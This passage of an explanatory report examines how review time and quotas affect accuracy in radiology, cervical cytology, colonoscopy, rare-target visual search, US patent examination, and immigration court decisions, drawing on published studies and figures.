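Within each hospital, radiologists who took longer over normal scans found slightly more polyps, but the faster hospital had the higher detection rate. Its radiologists averaged 17 minutes per normal scan and found polyps or cancer in 12.2% of patients, compared with 35 minutes and 9.5% at the slower hospital. The two hospitals had different equipment and possibly different patients, so this does not mean that speed improved detection, though a manager comparing two offices could easily conclude that it did.

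Obaro and colleagues recommend at least 20 minutes per scan and a break after four scans. The break may matter as much as the minimum time, since a radiologist who spends 20 minutes on every scan can still become tired over the day.

### The limit on cervical smears

Cytology is unusual in having a legal caseload cap. Cytotechnologists screen cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. The US Congress ordered a limit on their workload in 1988, after press reports that overworked laboratories had missed cancers. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, cytotechnologists may not screen more than 100 slides in eight hours, or more than 12.5 an hour. They must record how many slides they screen and how long they spend.

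At the limit, each slide gets an average of 4 minutes and 48 seconds. Like the moderators' daily targets, the cap allows more time for doubtful cases. It also addresses tiredness by limiting the day's total as well as the hourly pace.

The cap of 100 slides is a maximum, and some cytotechnologists may not be able to screen that many well. Laboratories are expected to set a limit for each cytotechnologist by comparing accuracy with productivity, so someone who starts missing abnormal cells at 70 slides a day should get a limit below 70.

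The way a laboratory counts slides can also weaken the cap. Some slides prepared from liquid samples count as half a slide, so a full day could include 200 of them at 2 minutes and 24 seconds each. Higher counts are generally considered acceptable when a computer has screened the slides first, because the cytotechnologist then examines a smaller area. These counts are reasonable only if the computer has chosen the right area.

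### How fast doctors withdraw a colonoscope

The best evidence on speed comes from colonoscopy. A doctor pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then looks for growths while slowly pulling it out. The time spent pulling it out is called the withdrawal time. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove on the spot.

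*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay et al., 2006) covers 2,053 screening examinations by 12 experienced doctors. In examinations where they removed nothing, the doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged at least six minutes found adenomas or similar growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. They found advanced growths in 6.4% of patients, compared with 2.6%.

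The gap is large, but it comes from a comparison of 12 doctors who chose their own pace. The slower doctors may also have cleaned the bowel better, looked behind more folds or been more skilled at recognising flat growths. If so, a fast doctor who took two more minutes would gain less than the comparison suggests.

*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,780 colonoscopies performed at seven Israeli units in 2025. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of patients in the fastest quarter of examinations and 36.5% in the slowest. The way time is measured matters here, because removing an adenoma takes time. Part of the difference therefore arises because finding an adenoma makes the examination longer.

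To correct for this, the researchers measured each doctor's usual pace only in examinations where the doctor found no polyp and took no tissue. They then compared how often each group found adenomas across all its patients.

| Group of doctors | Average inspection time | Patients in whom they found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 3.6 minutes | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 5.6 minutes | 20.9% |
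| Third quarter | 6.9 minutes | 23.0% |
| Slowest quarter | 8.6 minutes | 22.1% |

The difference shrinks from nearly fivefold to about 1.6-fold, and the benefit levels off at around seven minutes. This still compares different doctors, so it can't show what would happen if a fast doctor slowed down.

Patients of slower doctors may also get fewer cancers. In a study of 76,810 screening colonoscopies by 51 doctors in Minnesota, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, longer withdrawal times were associated with fewer cancers between examinations. That result matters more to patients than the number of growths found, but it too compares doctors who chose their own pace.

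### Trials that assigned the time

Several trials have randomly assigned colonoscopy withdrawal times. In one, four expert doctors performed either a three-minute or a six-minute withdrawal on each of about 200 patients. Every patient then had a second withdrawal of six minutes, to find what the first had missed. Three-minute withdrawals missed 48% of the adenomas found in the two examinations combined, compared with 23% for six-minute withdrawals. The true miss rates were probably higher, since the second withdrawal can miss adenomas too.

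In the same trial, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma was almost identical in the two groups, at 39% and 41%. A patient with three adenomas counts as a success once the doctor finds one, so this common measure of quality can hide many misses. An insurer that checked only whether its reviewers had found at least one problem in each file would likewise not see how many others they had missed.

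Extra time also helps beyond six minutes. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) describes a trial with 1,027 patients in which doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. The doctors found adenomas in 36.6% of patients with a nine-minute withdrawal and 27.1% with a six-minute one. Less experienced doctors improved the most, from 23.5% to 36.8%, which was about the average for the nine-minute group. The doctors knew which time they had been given, and some may have tried harder when they had longer.

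A later trial gave 733 people both a nine-minute and a six-minute examination, in random order. The first examination missed 14.5% of adenomas when it took nine minutes and 36.6% when it took six. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a nine-minute examination followed the six-minute one and vice versa, and the longer second examination was bound to find more missed adenomas. A fairer comparison is the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, which was 42.3% with nine minutes and 33.5% with six.

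These results are hard to reconcile with the levelling-off at seven minutes among the Israeli doctors. This may be because a doctor who normally takes nine minutes just works more slowly, whereas a doctor in a trial gets three minutes more than usual and tries to use them.

### When a minimum time does not help

A hospital that wants slower examinations can set a minimum time. Sawhney and colleagues tested this in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008), which followed 23,910 colonoscopies. All 42 endoscopists at their institution were asked to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. In examinations where they removed nothing, doctors met the target 65% of the time at the start and almost always by the end. The number of polyps found per colonoscopy, initially 0.48, did not rise overall or in any size group.

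The comparison by Barclay and colleagues suggests that slowing down should have clearly improved detection. In that study, fast doctors found growths in 11.8% of patients and slow doctors in 28.3%. If the same rates applied to the hurried and unhurried examinations here, slowing down the hurried 35% would have raised the overall rate from 22.5% to 28.3%, an increase of about a quarter. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the hurried examinations may have lasted six minutes rather than three. Even so, nearly 24,000 colonoscopies should have been enough to reveal a much smaller gain.

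Barclay and colleagues had more success with a minimum of eight minutes (*Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection*, 2008). Doctors found growths in 23.5% of patients in the earlier examinations and in 34.7% in 2,325 new ones. They also had to use particular techniques to inspect the bowel carefully. Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effects of the techniques or of having seen the earlier results.

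Together, the studies suggest that extra minutes help when people spend them looking. A doctor who must spend at least seven minutes can inspect the bowel in five, take two more over the last few centimetres, and still be logged as fully compliant. An insurance doctor with a minimum time per file could likewise leave each file open while answering email.

US guidelines have nevertheless moved towards longer times. In 2024, two gastroenterology societies raised the recommended average from six minutes to eight. Only 20 of the 107 doctors whose pace Khader and colleagues measured met the new standard the following year, while 64 met the old one.

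### Why people miss rare targets

Most review queues contain few wrong cases, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe and others demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" in 2005 by having people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

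The low-prevalence effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that miss rates have reached 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. Rarity may explain only part of those figures, since a hidden weapon would be hard to find even if half of all bags contained one.

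Because of this effect, improving the process that supplies the cases can weaken the review. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 cases are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of them, so 35 get through. Better software then cuts the number of wrong cases to ten, but the reviewers start missing 30%, so three get through. The whole system is much safer, but each remaining error is about four times as likely to get past the reviewers. A test in which half the cases are wrong would also overstate the share of errors they catch in the real queue.

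The drift-diffusion model predicts a similar effect that shrinks with more time. But when Wolfe and others tried seven ways of reducing the effect, neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs raised detection. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms, so part of the gain probably came from people being more willing to say that a target was present.

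Mind wandering may explain why slowing people down fails. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and they attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. More time with an image helps little if the person's attention is elsewhere.

### The measured losses compared

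| Task | Speeds or workloads compared | Loss at the higher speed or workload | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | Normal and double speed | Major misses rose from 6 to 16 in 60 scans | Assigned speed, but only five radiologists |
| X-rays, mostly of limbs | Unlimited time and 15 seconds | None detected | Random groups, but only 21 students |
| Brain and spine scans | Up to 19 and 67 to 90 per shift | Recorded errors rose from 1.34 to 3.03 per 1,000 | Large, but no adjustment for difficulty |
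| CT scans of the bowel | First scan of the day and fifth or later | Patients with confirmed polyps or cancer fell from 12.3% to 7.6% | Observational; probably reflects tiredness as well as speed |
| Colonoscopy | Six and three minutes | Missed adenomas rose from 23% to 48% | Randomised, with four doctors and about 200 patients |
| Colonoscopy | Nine and six minutes | Patients with an adenoma found fell from 36.6% to 27.1% | Randomised, with 1,027 patients |
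| Colonoscopy | Doctors averaging at least six minutes and those averaging less | Patients with growths found fell from 28.3% to 11.8% | Compares 12 doctors who chose their own pace |
| Colonoscopy | With and without full compliance with a seven-minute floor | None detected | Before and after, with 42 doctors and no control group |

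## Do patent examiners with less time grant more patents?

American patent examiners get fewer hours per application as they are promoted, so researchers can follow the same people doing the same job with less time. As they are promoted, examiners grant a larger share of applications. It is less certain how much of the increase comes from having less time, and how many of the extra patents are invalid.

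### Why an examiner who finds nothing must grant

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the applicant would own. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and then accepts or rejects the claims in a letter called an office action. The applicant can argue or narrow the claims, after which the examiner allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Even a final rejection need not end the process, because applicants can pay to start again. About 40% of applications filed in fiscal 2016 were repeats, according to *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017).

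The law presumes that an application meets the requirements unless the patent office shows otherwise, so an examiner who cannot state grounds for rejection must grant the patent. Examiners must give written reasons for a rejection but almost none for an allowance.

Some grounds for rejecting a patent application take much longer to establish than others. Suppose someone applies to patent an umbrella with a torch in its handle. If the examiner finds an earlier document showing the same umbrella, that document alone proves the invention is not new. Otherwise the examiner may find one document showing an umbrella with a hollow handle and another showing a torch in a walking stick, and then has to explain why combining them would have been obvious to a skilled designer. If time runs out when the examiner has found only the first of these two, the applicant may get the patent, so haste should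 produce more wrong grants than wrong rejections.

### How the office sets the hours

The USPTO gives each type of technology an "expectancy", the number of hours that an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale gets for one application. The current range is about 19 to 35 hours, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). For other grades, the office divides the expectancy by a position factor:

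hours per application = expectancy / position factor

The factor is 0.7 at grade 7, 1.0 at grade 12 and 1.35 at grade 14, so an examiner promoted from grade 7 to grade 14 gets 48% less time for the same application. The allotted time covers everything from the first reading to the last reply to the applicant's lawyer.

Examiners earn credit by sending out office actions. Each application is worth two "counts". An examiner gets 1.25 counts for a first rejection and 0.75 for a later step, or the full two at once for allowing the application in the first office action (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019, *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*). The office converts counts into hours and compares them with the hours the examiner spent. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work has met 105% of the goal.

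Like moderators with a daily target, examiners can average their time over many applications. But the patent office strongly encourages them to meet their goal every two weeks, which limits how long they can fall behind on a difficult case.

### The same examiners before and after promotion

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, law professors Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used this system to study the effect of review time. They collected more than a million applications that almost 9,000 examiners finished between 2002 and 2012, and matched them with staff records showing each examiner's grade. Of these applications, 68% led to patents.

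Each promotion cut the hours allotted per application by roughly 10% to 15%. The study compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so the result can't arise simply because consistently lenient examiners are promoted quickly.

| Grade | Hours for a simple tool | Hours for an AI invention | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | The same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
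| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Grant rates rose with each promotion, by 10 to 19 percentage points in total as the hours fell by about half. The 10-point figure comes from an analysis that separates promotion from experience by grouping examiners by years at the office. Experience also affected grant rates, which rose by about 7 points after an examiner's first two years, stayed level for a while, and then fell back.

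Within each grade, examiners regularly move up to a higher salary "step" without losing any time. Between promotions, grant rates eventually fell, whereas they should have kept rising if seniority or a bigger salary made examiners more generous. After more than eight years at grade 14, examiners had a grant rate over 5 percentage points lower than in their first years at that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until a promotion takes away some of the time they need to write them.

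The comparison is also valid only if senior examiners do not get better applications. Examiners work in units of eight to 15 people who handle similar technology, and former supervisors told Frakes and Wasserman that they assigned applications without judging their merits. The researchers also checked two characteristics that an examiner cannot affect, namely whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had filed abroad first. These varied little as examiners were promoted, especially from grade 11 upwards. Righi and Simcoe later found that examiners specialise more than this account suggests, but found little evidence that supervisors consider an application's merits when assigning it.

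The share of rejections that rested on obviousness, 45% on average, was also 5 points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7. Examiners also seem to have searched less, since their share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted fell by 5 points, though only by 2 after adjusting for experience. This share is a rough measure of searching because it depends on how much prior art the applicant supplied and leaves out every application that failed.

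### Time, supervision or experience?

Promotion also brings less supervision. Below grade 13, another examiner must sign off on every decision. Some grade 13 examiners can sign their own first office actions, and grade 14 examiners can sign everything themselves. Examiners might grant more patents after promotion because less of their work is checked.

Signing authority cannot easily explain the whole increase, since most of it came before examiners had any. In the table, the last two steps account for less than 4 points in either column. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks earlier. But examiners who were merely getting lazy would probably have cut back on every kind of rejection, and obviousness rejections fell much more consistently than the others. The pattern within grades would also require supervisors to have relaxed their checks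 after each promotion and then tightened them again.

Experience is harder to rule out as an explanation at the lower grades. Only 16% of grade 7 examiners stay at that grade for more than a year, so separating the effect of time from that of experience relies on an unusual group who waited longer for promotion. *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) calls this separation very challenging and urges the USPTO to run controlled experiments. The evidence is stronger from grade 12 upwards, where examiners often stay at the same grade for several years.

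*Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu, 2021) is the main challenge to this line of research. An earlier version appears in the thesis by Wilson-deGrazia, who did much of the work while at the USPTO. The paper is about examiner's amendments, in which an examiner contacts the applicant before the first office action and they agree on changes that make the claims acceptable. The record shows an immediate allowance, even though the examiner found problems and had them fixed.

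According to the thesis, examiners use these amendments more as they gain experience. Once the researchers accounted for this, immediate allowances no longer increased with years of experience, and grade 14 was the only grade at which they increased. Examination quality with these amendments was about the same as when an examiner rejected an application once and then allowed it. The amendments also cut the time between the first action and the final decision by more than half.

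A senior examiner who spends less time on an application may therefore be more efficient and no less careful. But the study measured how often examiners allow an application in their first office action, while Frakes and Wasserman measured whether the applicant ever got a patent. An amendment that lets an examiner allow an application in the first action, instead of rejecting it and allowing it later, raises the final grant rate only if some of those applicants would otherwise have given up. Even in deGrazia's results, a difference remains at grade 14, where examiners have the least time in the table and the most freedom.

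### Are the extra patents invalid?

A higher grant rate among senior examiners could mean that they miss more bad applications, or that junior examiners reject too many good ones. To distinguish these explanations, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan. Those patent offices use broadly similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices granted a patent in 44% of these cases. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at grade 14 than for patents the same examiners had granted at grade 7.

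A drop of 7 points in the average implies a much larger gap between the extra patents and the rest. Suppose an examiner at grade 7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and both foreign offices accept half of those, or 30. At grade 14 the examiner grants 75, of which the foreign offices accept 43%, or about 32. So only about two of the 15 extra patents have passed both offices. The estimate is imprecise, and the true drop could be as small as 3 points. About five of the 15 would then have passed, still fewer than the seven or eight expected if the extra patents were as good as the others.

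This is good evidence that the extra patents are weaker than average, but it doesn't show that they are invalid. More than half of the US patents in the sample failed in Europe or Japan, and it is unlikely that all of those are invalid. Applicants may also abandon a foreign application because they lose interest in that market. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they acknowledge that the extra patents may not all fall below the legal standard. A court would have to examine a random sample of them to find out how many do.

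Some researchers are more optimistic about the system as a whole. Matcham, in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, describes a model of examination which implies that screening is relatively effective, largely because examiners are well motivated. Time per case could still matter, since even motivated examiners can run out of time.

### When haste produces rejections

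*Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman's written answers to US senators in 2019, reported an update with five more years of applications. Adjusted for experience, the grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, a difference at the top of the original range. The update implied that doubling examiners' hours would lower the overall grant rate by about 19 percentage points, which would mean about 80,000 fewer patents a year.

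Wasserman also described a study of deadlines that complicates the link between rushing and granting patents. When a deadline is close, examiners often send out a poor first rejection. The applicant responds, and the examiner then has to do the work that should have been done before the rejection. These applications take longer and go through more rounds of review.

The count system helps explain this. A first rejection earns 1.25 counts and does not end the case, so an examiner who is short of counts on the last day of a two-week period can send a weak rejection and fix it later. A deadline affects the next letter an examiner sends, while the total hours allowed for an application affect its final outcome. An office that looked only at its rejection rate in a busy week might conclude that time pressure makes examiners stricter.

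Longer examination could save applicants money if better first actions prevented wasted rounds. Wasserman estimated that doubling the hours would eliminate 0.56 rounds per application. At about $2,500 in legal fees per round and 430,000 applications a year, that comes to $602 million. The estimate assumes that lawyers would charge no more to answer a more thorough rejection. Their typical fees stayed flat after the USPTO added two hours to every application in 2010, but they might not after a much larger increase.

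### Would more time be worth the money?

The legal scholar Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that giving examiners more time would not be worth the money. Most patents are never used, and very few reach a court or a licensing negotiation. He thought society should instead pay for judges to thoroughly examine the few patents that matter, and accept that the patent office will grant some bad ones.

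Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reached the opposite conclusion. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* sets out their estimates for doubling examination time:

| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of the extra examination | 660 |
| Saved in federal lawsuits | 491 |
| Saved in challenges before the patent office's own tribunal | 112 |
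| Saved by applicants through fewer rounds of review | 301 |
| Total saved | 904 |

The authors got the $301 million by halving Wasserman's estimate of $602 million. Their conclusion still depends on it, because the other two savings add up to $603 million, slightly less than the cost. But the table leaves out the harm that invalid patents do when nobody challenges them, such as higher prices and abandoned research. Including it would strengthen the case for more time, though a full account would also have to include any valid inventions that examiners wrongly rejected.

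The estimated savings in court also rely on a 44% fall in the number of patents that lead to lawsuits, although the total number of patents would fall by only about 27%. The patents no longer granted would therefore have to be more likely than others to end up in court. That is plausible if weak patents attract disputes, but it means that the average litigation rate cannot simply be applied to them.

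Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, objects that even with twice the time, examiners would not find all the best prior art. A company facing a lawsuit may spend a million dollars or more looking for it, while an applicant spends perhaps $10,000 to $20,000 on getting the patent. Some invalid patents would therefore survive, but extra hours could still stop others. Quinn also points out that the office already struggles to hire and keep good examiners, which is a more serious objection in practice. If the office doubled the hours per application without hiring anyone, it could finish only half as many, and inventors would wait much longer.

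Frakes and Wasserman have also proposed a cheaper change, moving some time from junior examiners to senior ones. An applicant's chances would then depend less on which examiner got the application. But junior examiners might grant more patents if they had less time, so the total number of invalid patents could stay about the same.

Time is not the only influence on the grant rate. Frakes and Wasserman found that the patent office granted more patents when it was short of money, particularly to the kinds of applicants who would later pay it the most in fees. Wasserman also describes 2010 to 2012 as more permissive than the years just before, even though examiners gained two hours per application in 2010. A change in the office's leadership or priorities can hide the effect of a modest change in hours.

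### The plan for fiscal 2026

On 1 October 2025 the USPTO introduced an appraisal plan that gives many examiners less time. The plan raised the position factor for grade 15 from 1.35 to 1.45. It also raised the production needed for a "fully successful" rating from 95% of the goal to 100%, so an examiner who reaches 97% now gets a "marginal" rating.

For an application with an expectancy of 19 hours, the changes work out as follows:

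| Examiner | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 15, official allowance | 14.1 hours | 13.1 hours | −7% |
| Grade 15, slowest pace for a passing rating | 14.8 hours | 13.1 hours | −12% |
| Grade 14, slowest pace for a passing rating | 14.8 hours | 14.1 hours | −5% |
| Grade 12, slowest pace for a passing rating | 20.0 hours | 19.0 hours | −5% |

Production now counts for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%. Quality also counts for 40%, while the weight given to meeting time limits for individual steps fell from 30% to 10%.

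The plan also limits extra time for particular tasks. Examiners get one hour per new or restarted application to interview the applicant, and need a supervisor's approval for more. Datta and Shinbashi (2026), in *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means*, describe the first hour as automatic. Restricting further interviews could discourage the negotiated amendments that deGrazia and colleagues found useful. Examiners now get an extra hour to read an applicant's list of prior art only if it has at least 50 references, whereas ten pages of such lists used to be enough.

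At the same time, the office increased supervision. Supervisors must examine at least four office actions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two. They must also check every first action by examiners with signing authority before it goes out, though this quicker check covers only the main claims and any others the examiner would allow.

If 12 senior examiners each complete four first actions in two weeks, their supervisor has 48 to check, which takes 12 hours at 15 minutes each. A 15-minute check could catch an unclear explanation, but would leave little time to search for prior art that the examiner had missed.

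Some examiners told Robertson that they expected quality to fall (*As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*, 2025). The office had ended union representation for its patent staff a month before the plan took effect, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025).

If the relationship in the promotion study still holds, a 7% cut in hours would raise the grant rate by only one or two percentage points. This estimate is uncertain for grade 15 examiners, whom Frakes and Wasserman left out of their main analysis because official records gave conflicting figures for how much time they had.

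### What has happened since

The backlog of applications waiting for a first examination fell from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 on 6 April 2026, according to a press release from USPTO (2026). For the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had sent out more first actions in the fiscal year so far than the office had received new applications. The office was also hiring examiners and giving them AI tools, so the plan may not explain the whole decline.

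The press release also states that the office exceeded all its targets for legally correct decisions. The figures behind such statements are disputed. Wasserman called an earlier report's figure of 92% to 97% correct decisions overly optimistic. Examiners hired in permissive years kept granting more patents throughout their careers, which would be surprising if nearly all examiners applied the law the same way.

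It is too early to judge the plan's effect from grant rates. *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the share of resolved applications that became patents had dipped to 75%, although less time should have raised it. But this measure lags behind examiners' decisions. Applicants have three months to pay for a patent after the examiner allows it, and up to six months to respond to a final rejection (Patently-O, *The Third Way*, 2026). Many applications resolved early in 2026 therefore reflect decisions made before the plan. Patently-O also tracks grants by the date of the examiner's decision, which avoids the delay, but that series stops in June 2025.

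New guidance on which inventions qualify for a patent has also changed decisions. Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO* found that the rejection rate in a unit handling AI inventions fell from 68–74% in the first seven months of 2025 to about 60–63% from December on. In a unit handling financial and business software, it stayed between 82% and 87% for most of the period, then dipped to about 79% in early 2026. The ten-point drop in the AI unit is far larger than we would expect from a 7% cut in hours, and its timing fits the guidance.

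Comparing grades 14 and 15 could separate these influences. Examiners at both grades face the new guidance, the 100% standard and the extra checks, but only those at grade 15 lost another 7% of their hours. If time matters as much as the promotion study suggests, grade 15 examiners' grant rate should rise slightly relative to that of grade 14 examiners in the same technology.

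## Do completion quotas change what immigration judges decide?

In October 2018 the Justice Department set a completion quota for US immigration judges, and over the next year they ordered more people to leave the country. The quota probably caused part of that increase. It is less clear whether judges changed their decisions because they had less time or because they feared for their jobs. Asylum seekers have to prove their claims, so a case that nobody has time to develop is more likely to end in deportation. Patent applicants, by contrast, tend to gain when examiners run short of time, because an examiner has to justify a rejection.

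### Judges who answer to the attorney general

Immigration judges decide whether people whom the government wants to deport may stay. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), an agency of the Justice Department, so they answer to the attorney general and lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. A government lawyer argues for deportation, and the judge examines the case and can stop the deportation. Many people defend themselves by applying for asylum, which protects those who fear persecution in their home country. If every defence fails, the case usually ends in a removal order.

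When someone misses a hearing, the judge can order them removed in absentia, without hearing their side. The judge should first check that the government sent proper notice of the hearing, and can postpone the case if that is in doubt. Such an order may take only minutes. The person can't appeal it directly, and a judge may cancel it only on narrow grounds.

The 2018 plan required each judge to complete at least 700 cases a year and to have no more than 15% of them overturned on appeal. It also set deadlines, such as finishing 95% of full hearings on the day first scheduled. A judge who fell short could be rated "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory", whereas earlier targets had carried no penalty.

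A judge who works 220 eight-hour days a year has to complete 3.2 cases a day to reach 700, or one every two and a half hours. That time has to cover preliminary hearings, motions, reading and the decision. Suppose a contested asylum case takes four hours in all and an order in absentia takes 15 minutes. A judge who heard only contested cases would complete 440 a year. To reach 700, the judge would need about 277 orders in absentia alongside 423 contested cases. When someone misses a hearing, ordering their removal counts as a completion, but postponing the hearing does not.

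### What changed after October 2018

Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues studied 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before and the year after the quota. They looked at orders in absentia as a share of hearings, and at removal orders on the merits, which judges issue after considering the facts of a case.

Both rose sharply, but the cases had also changed. To account for this, the researchers matched each later decision with earlier ones by the same judge in the same place. The people in the matched cases also shared a nationality and language, and were alike in whether they had a lawyer, had applied for asylum and were in detention.

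| | Orders in absentia (share of hearings) | Removal orders on the merits (share of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the quota | 13.4% | 30.7% |
| Year after | 18.3% | 38.8% |
| Unadjusted change | +4.9 points | +8.1 points |
| Change after matching | About +1 point | +2.2 points |

The unadjusted figures would therefore overstate the quota's effect by a factor of about four or five. But one percentage point of all hearings is still a lot of people. The researchers estimate that the quota led to roughly 5,000 extra orders in absentia in the first year, and nearly 7,000 extra removal orders on the merits.

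The second number, 7,000, is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The unadjusted merits percentages cover people outside detention, and judges ordered between 1,000 and 2,000 of them removed each month. At those volumes, 2.2 points would amount to perhaps 700 to 1,400 orders a year, so most of the 7,000 would have to come from detained people. The percentage is safer to rely on.

The timing supports a real effect of the quota, which began on 1 October 2018. Removal orders were still clearly higher after that date when the researchers compared only the two months on either side of it. When they pretended that the quota had started on other dates, the estimated effects were smaller.

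But every immigration judge came under the quota at once, so there were no judges without a quota to compare them with. Attorney General Jeff Sessions also issued several binding legal rulings in 2018. One in June narrowed asylum for victims of domestic and gang violence, and one in August made it harder for judges to postpone cases. Matching similar people cannot remove the effect of these rulings on their cases.

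Another weakness of the result for orders in absentia is that the study counted them as a share of all hearings, although a judge can issue one only when someone fails to appear. If more people missed their hearings after October 2018, that share would have risen even if judges had treated absences as before. The share of missed hearings that ended in a removal order would better measure what judges did.

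### Less time, fear or a signal?

A quota can change decisions in at least three ways. Judges may have too little time to develop a case, they may fear a bad rating, or they may take the quota as a sign of which decisions their superiors want. Judges almost certainly knew what Sessions wanted, because he had told them that volume was critical and that he wanted an end to "unlawfulness" in the immigration system.

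The changes differed between judges, which is evidence against a shortage of time as the only explanation. Blasingame and colleagues used voter records to identify the judges' political parties. Democrats, who made up about half the group, became 3.6 points more likely to order removal on the merits and 1.6 points more likely to do so in absentia. Neither change was distinguishable from zero among Republicans. Removal orders on the merits also rose by 3.7 points among women and among judges who had worked in legal aid. Every judge had the same quota of 700, so a lack of time alone should have affected Republicans too.

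This argument isn't conclusive. Judges who had granted more applications may also have been slower, and so had to speed up more to meet the quota. Judges who already ordered nearly everyone removed had little room to order more. Former prosecutors and judges with military service also issued more orders in absentia, although the researchers had expected these groups to change little.

The limit on overturned decisions gave judges another reason to decide differently. Appeals go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the Justice Department, where judges chosen by the Trump administration came to hold most of the seats. Judges who expected the board to side with the government could protect their ratings by granting relief less often. Orders in absentia were especially attractive because they were quick and carried little risk of appeal. Time pressure and fear of being overturned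 would both lead judges to issue more of these orders, so we can't tell from their rise which mattered more.

Sessions had been calling for speed since 2017, but removal orders jumped when the penalties took effect. That timing fits fear of the penalties better than a response to his signal alone. Comparing judges by their pace before the quota could help show whether fear or lack of time explains the jump. A judge who already completed 900 cases a year had no need to hurry. If that judge's removal orders rose as much as those of a colleague who had completed 500, lack of time would be a poor explanation.

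Output can also rise without a higher refusal rate. *Speeding Up the Asylum Process Leads to Mixed Results* (2022), by TRAC, a nonprofit research project that analyses court records, reports that asylum decisions more than doubled, from 24,810 in fiscal 2021 to 51,607 in fiscal 2022. The share granted rose from 36% to 46%. These increases came in the year after EOIR withdrew the individual quotas. Among individual judges, too, high output did not always go with a high refusal rate. According to TRAC's *Quality vs Quantity* (2022), 33 judges each decided more than 1,000 asylum cases over six years. The busiest refused 89% of 2,554 applicants, but others in the group granted asylum to the vast majority of theirs.

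### Fast and ordinary asylum dockets

In 2021 the Biden administration created a different kind of time pressure by placing certain families who had crossed the border on a "Dedicated Docket", where judges aimed to decide each case within 300 days of the first hearing. In fiscal 2022 these cases took an average of 276 days from the government's first filing to the decision on asylum. Judges granted asylum in 28% of them, compared with 52% of cases on the ordinary docket.

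These deadlines limit how long a family has to prepare. They don't directly limit how long a judge spends on the case, and a judge could still hear a fast case for six hours. But a deadline can weaken the decision, because a family with little time to prepare may have little evidence to present, however long the hearing lasts.

| Time from first filing to decision | Share granted asylum, fiscal 2022 |
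|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 21% |
| 3 to 18 months | 33% |
| 18 months to 3 years | 56% |
| Over 3 years | 52% |

The people in these groups differ in many ways. Detained applicants, whose cases usually move fastest, won asylum 15% of the time. Success rates also differed widely by nationality, at 89% for Eritreans and 16% for Brazilians.

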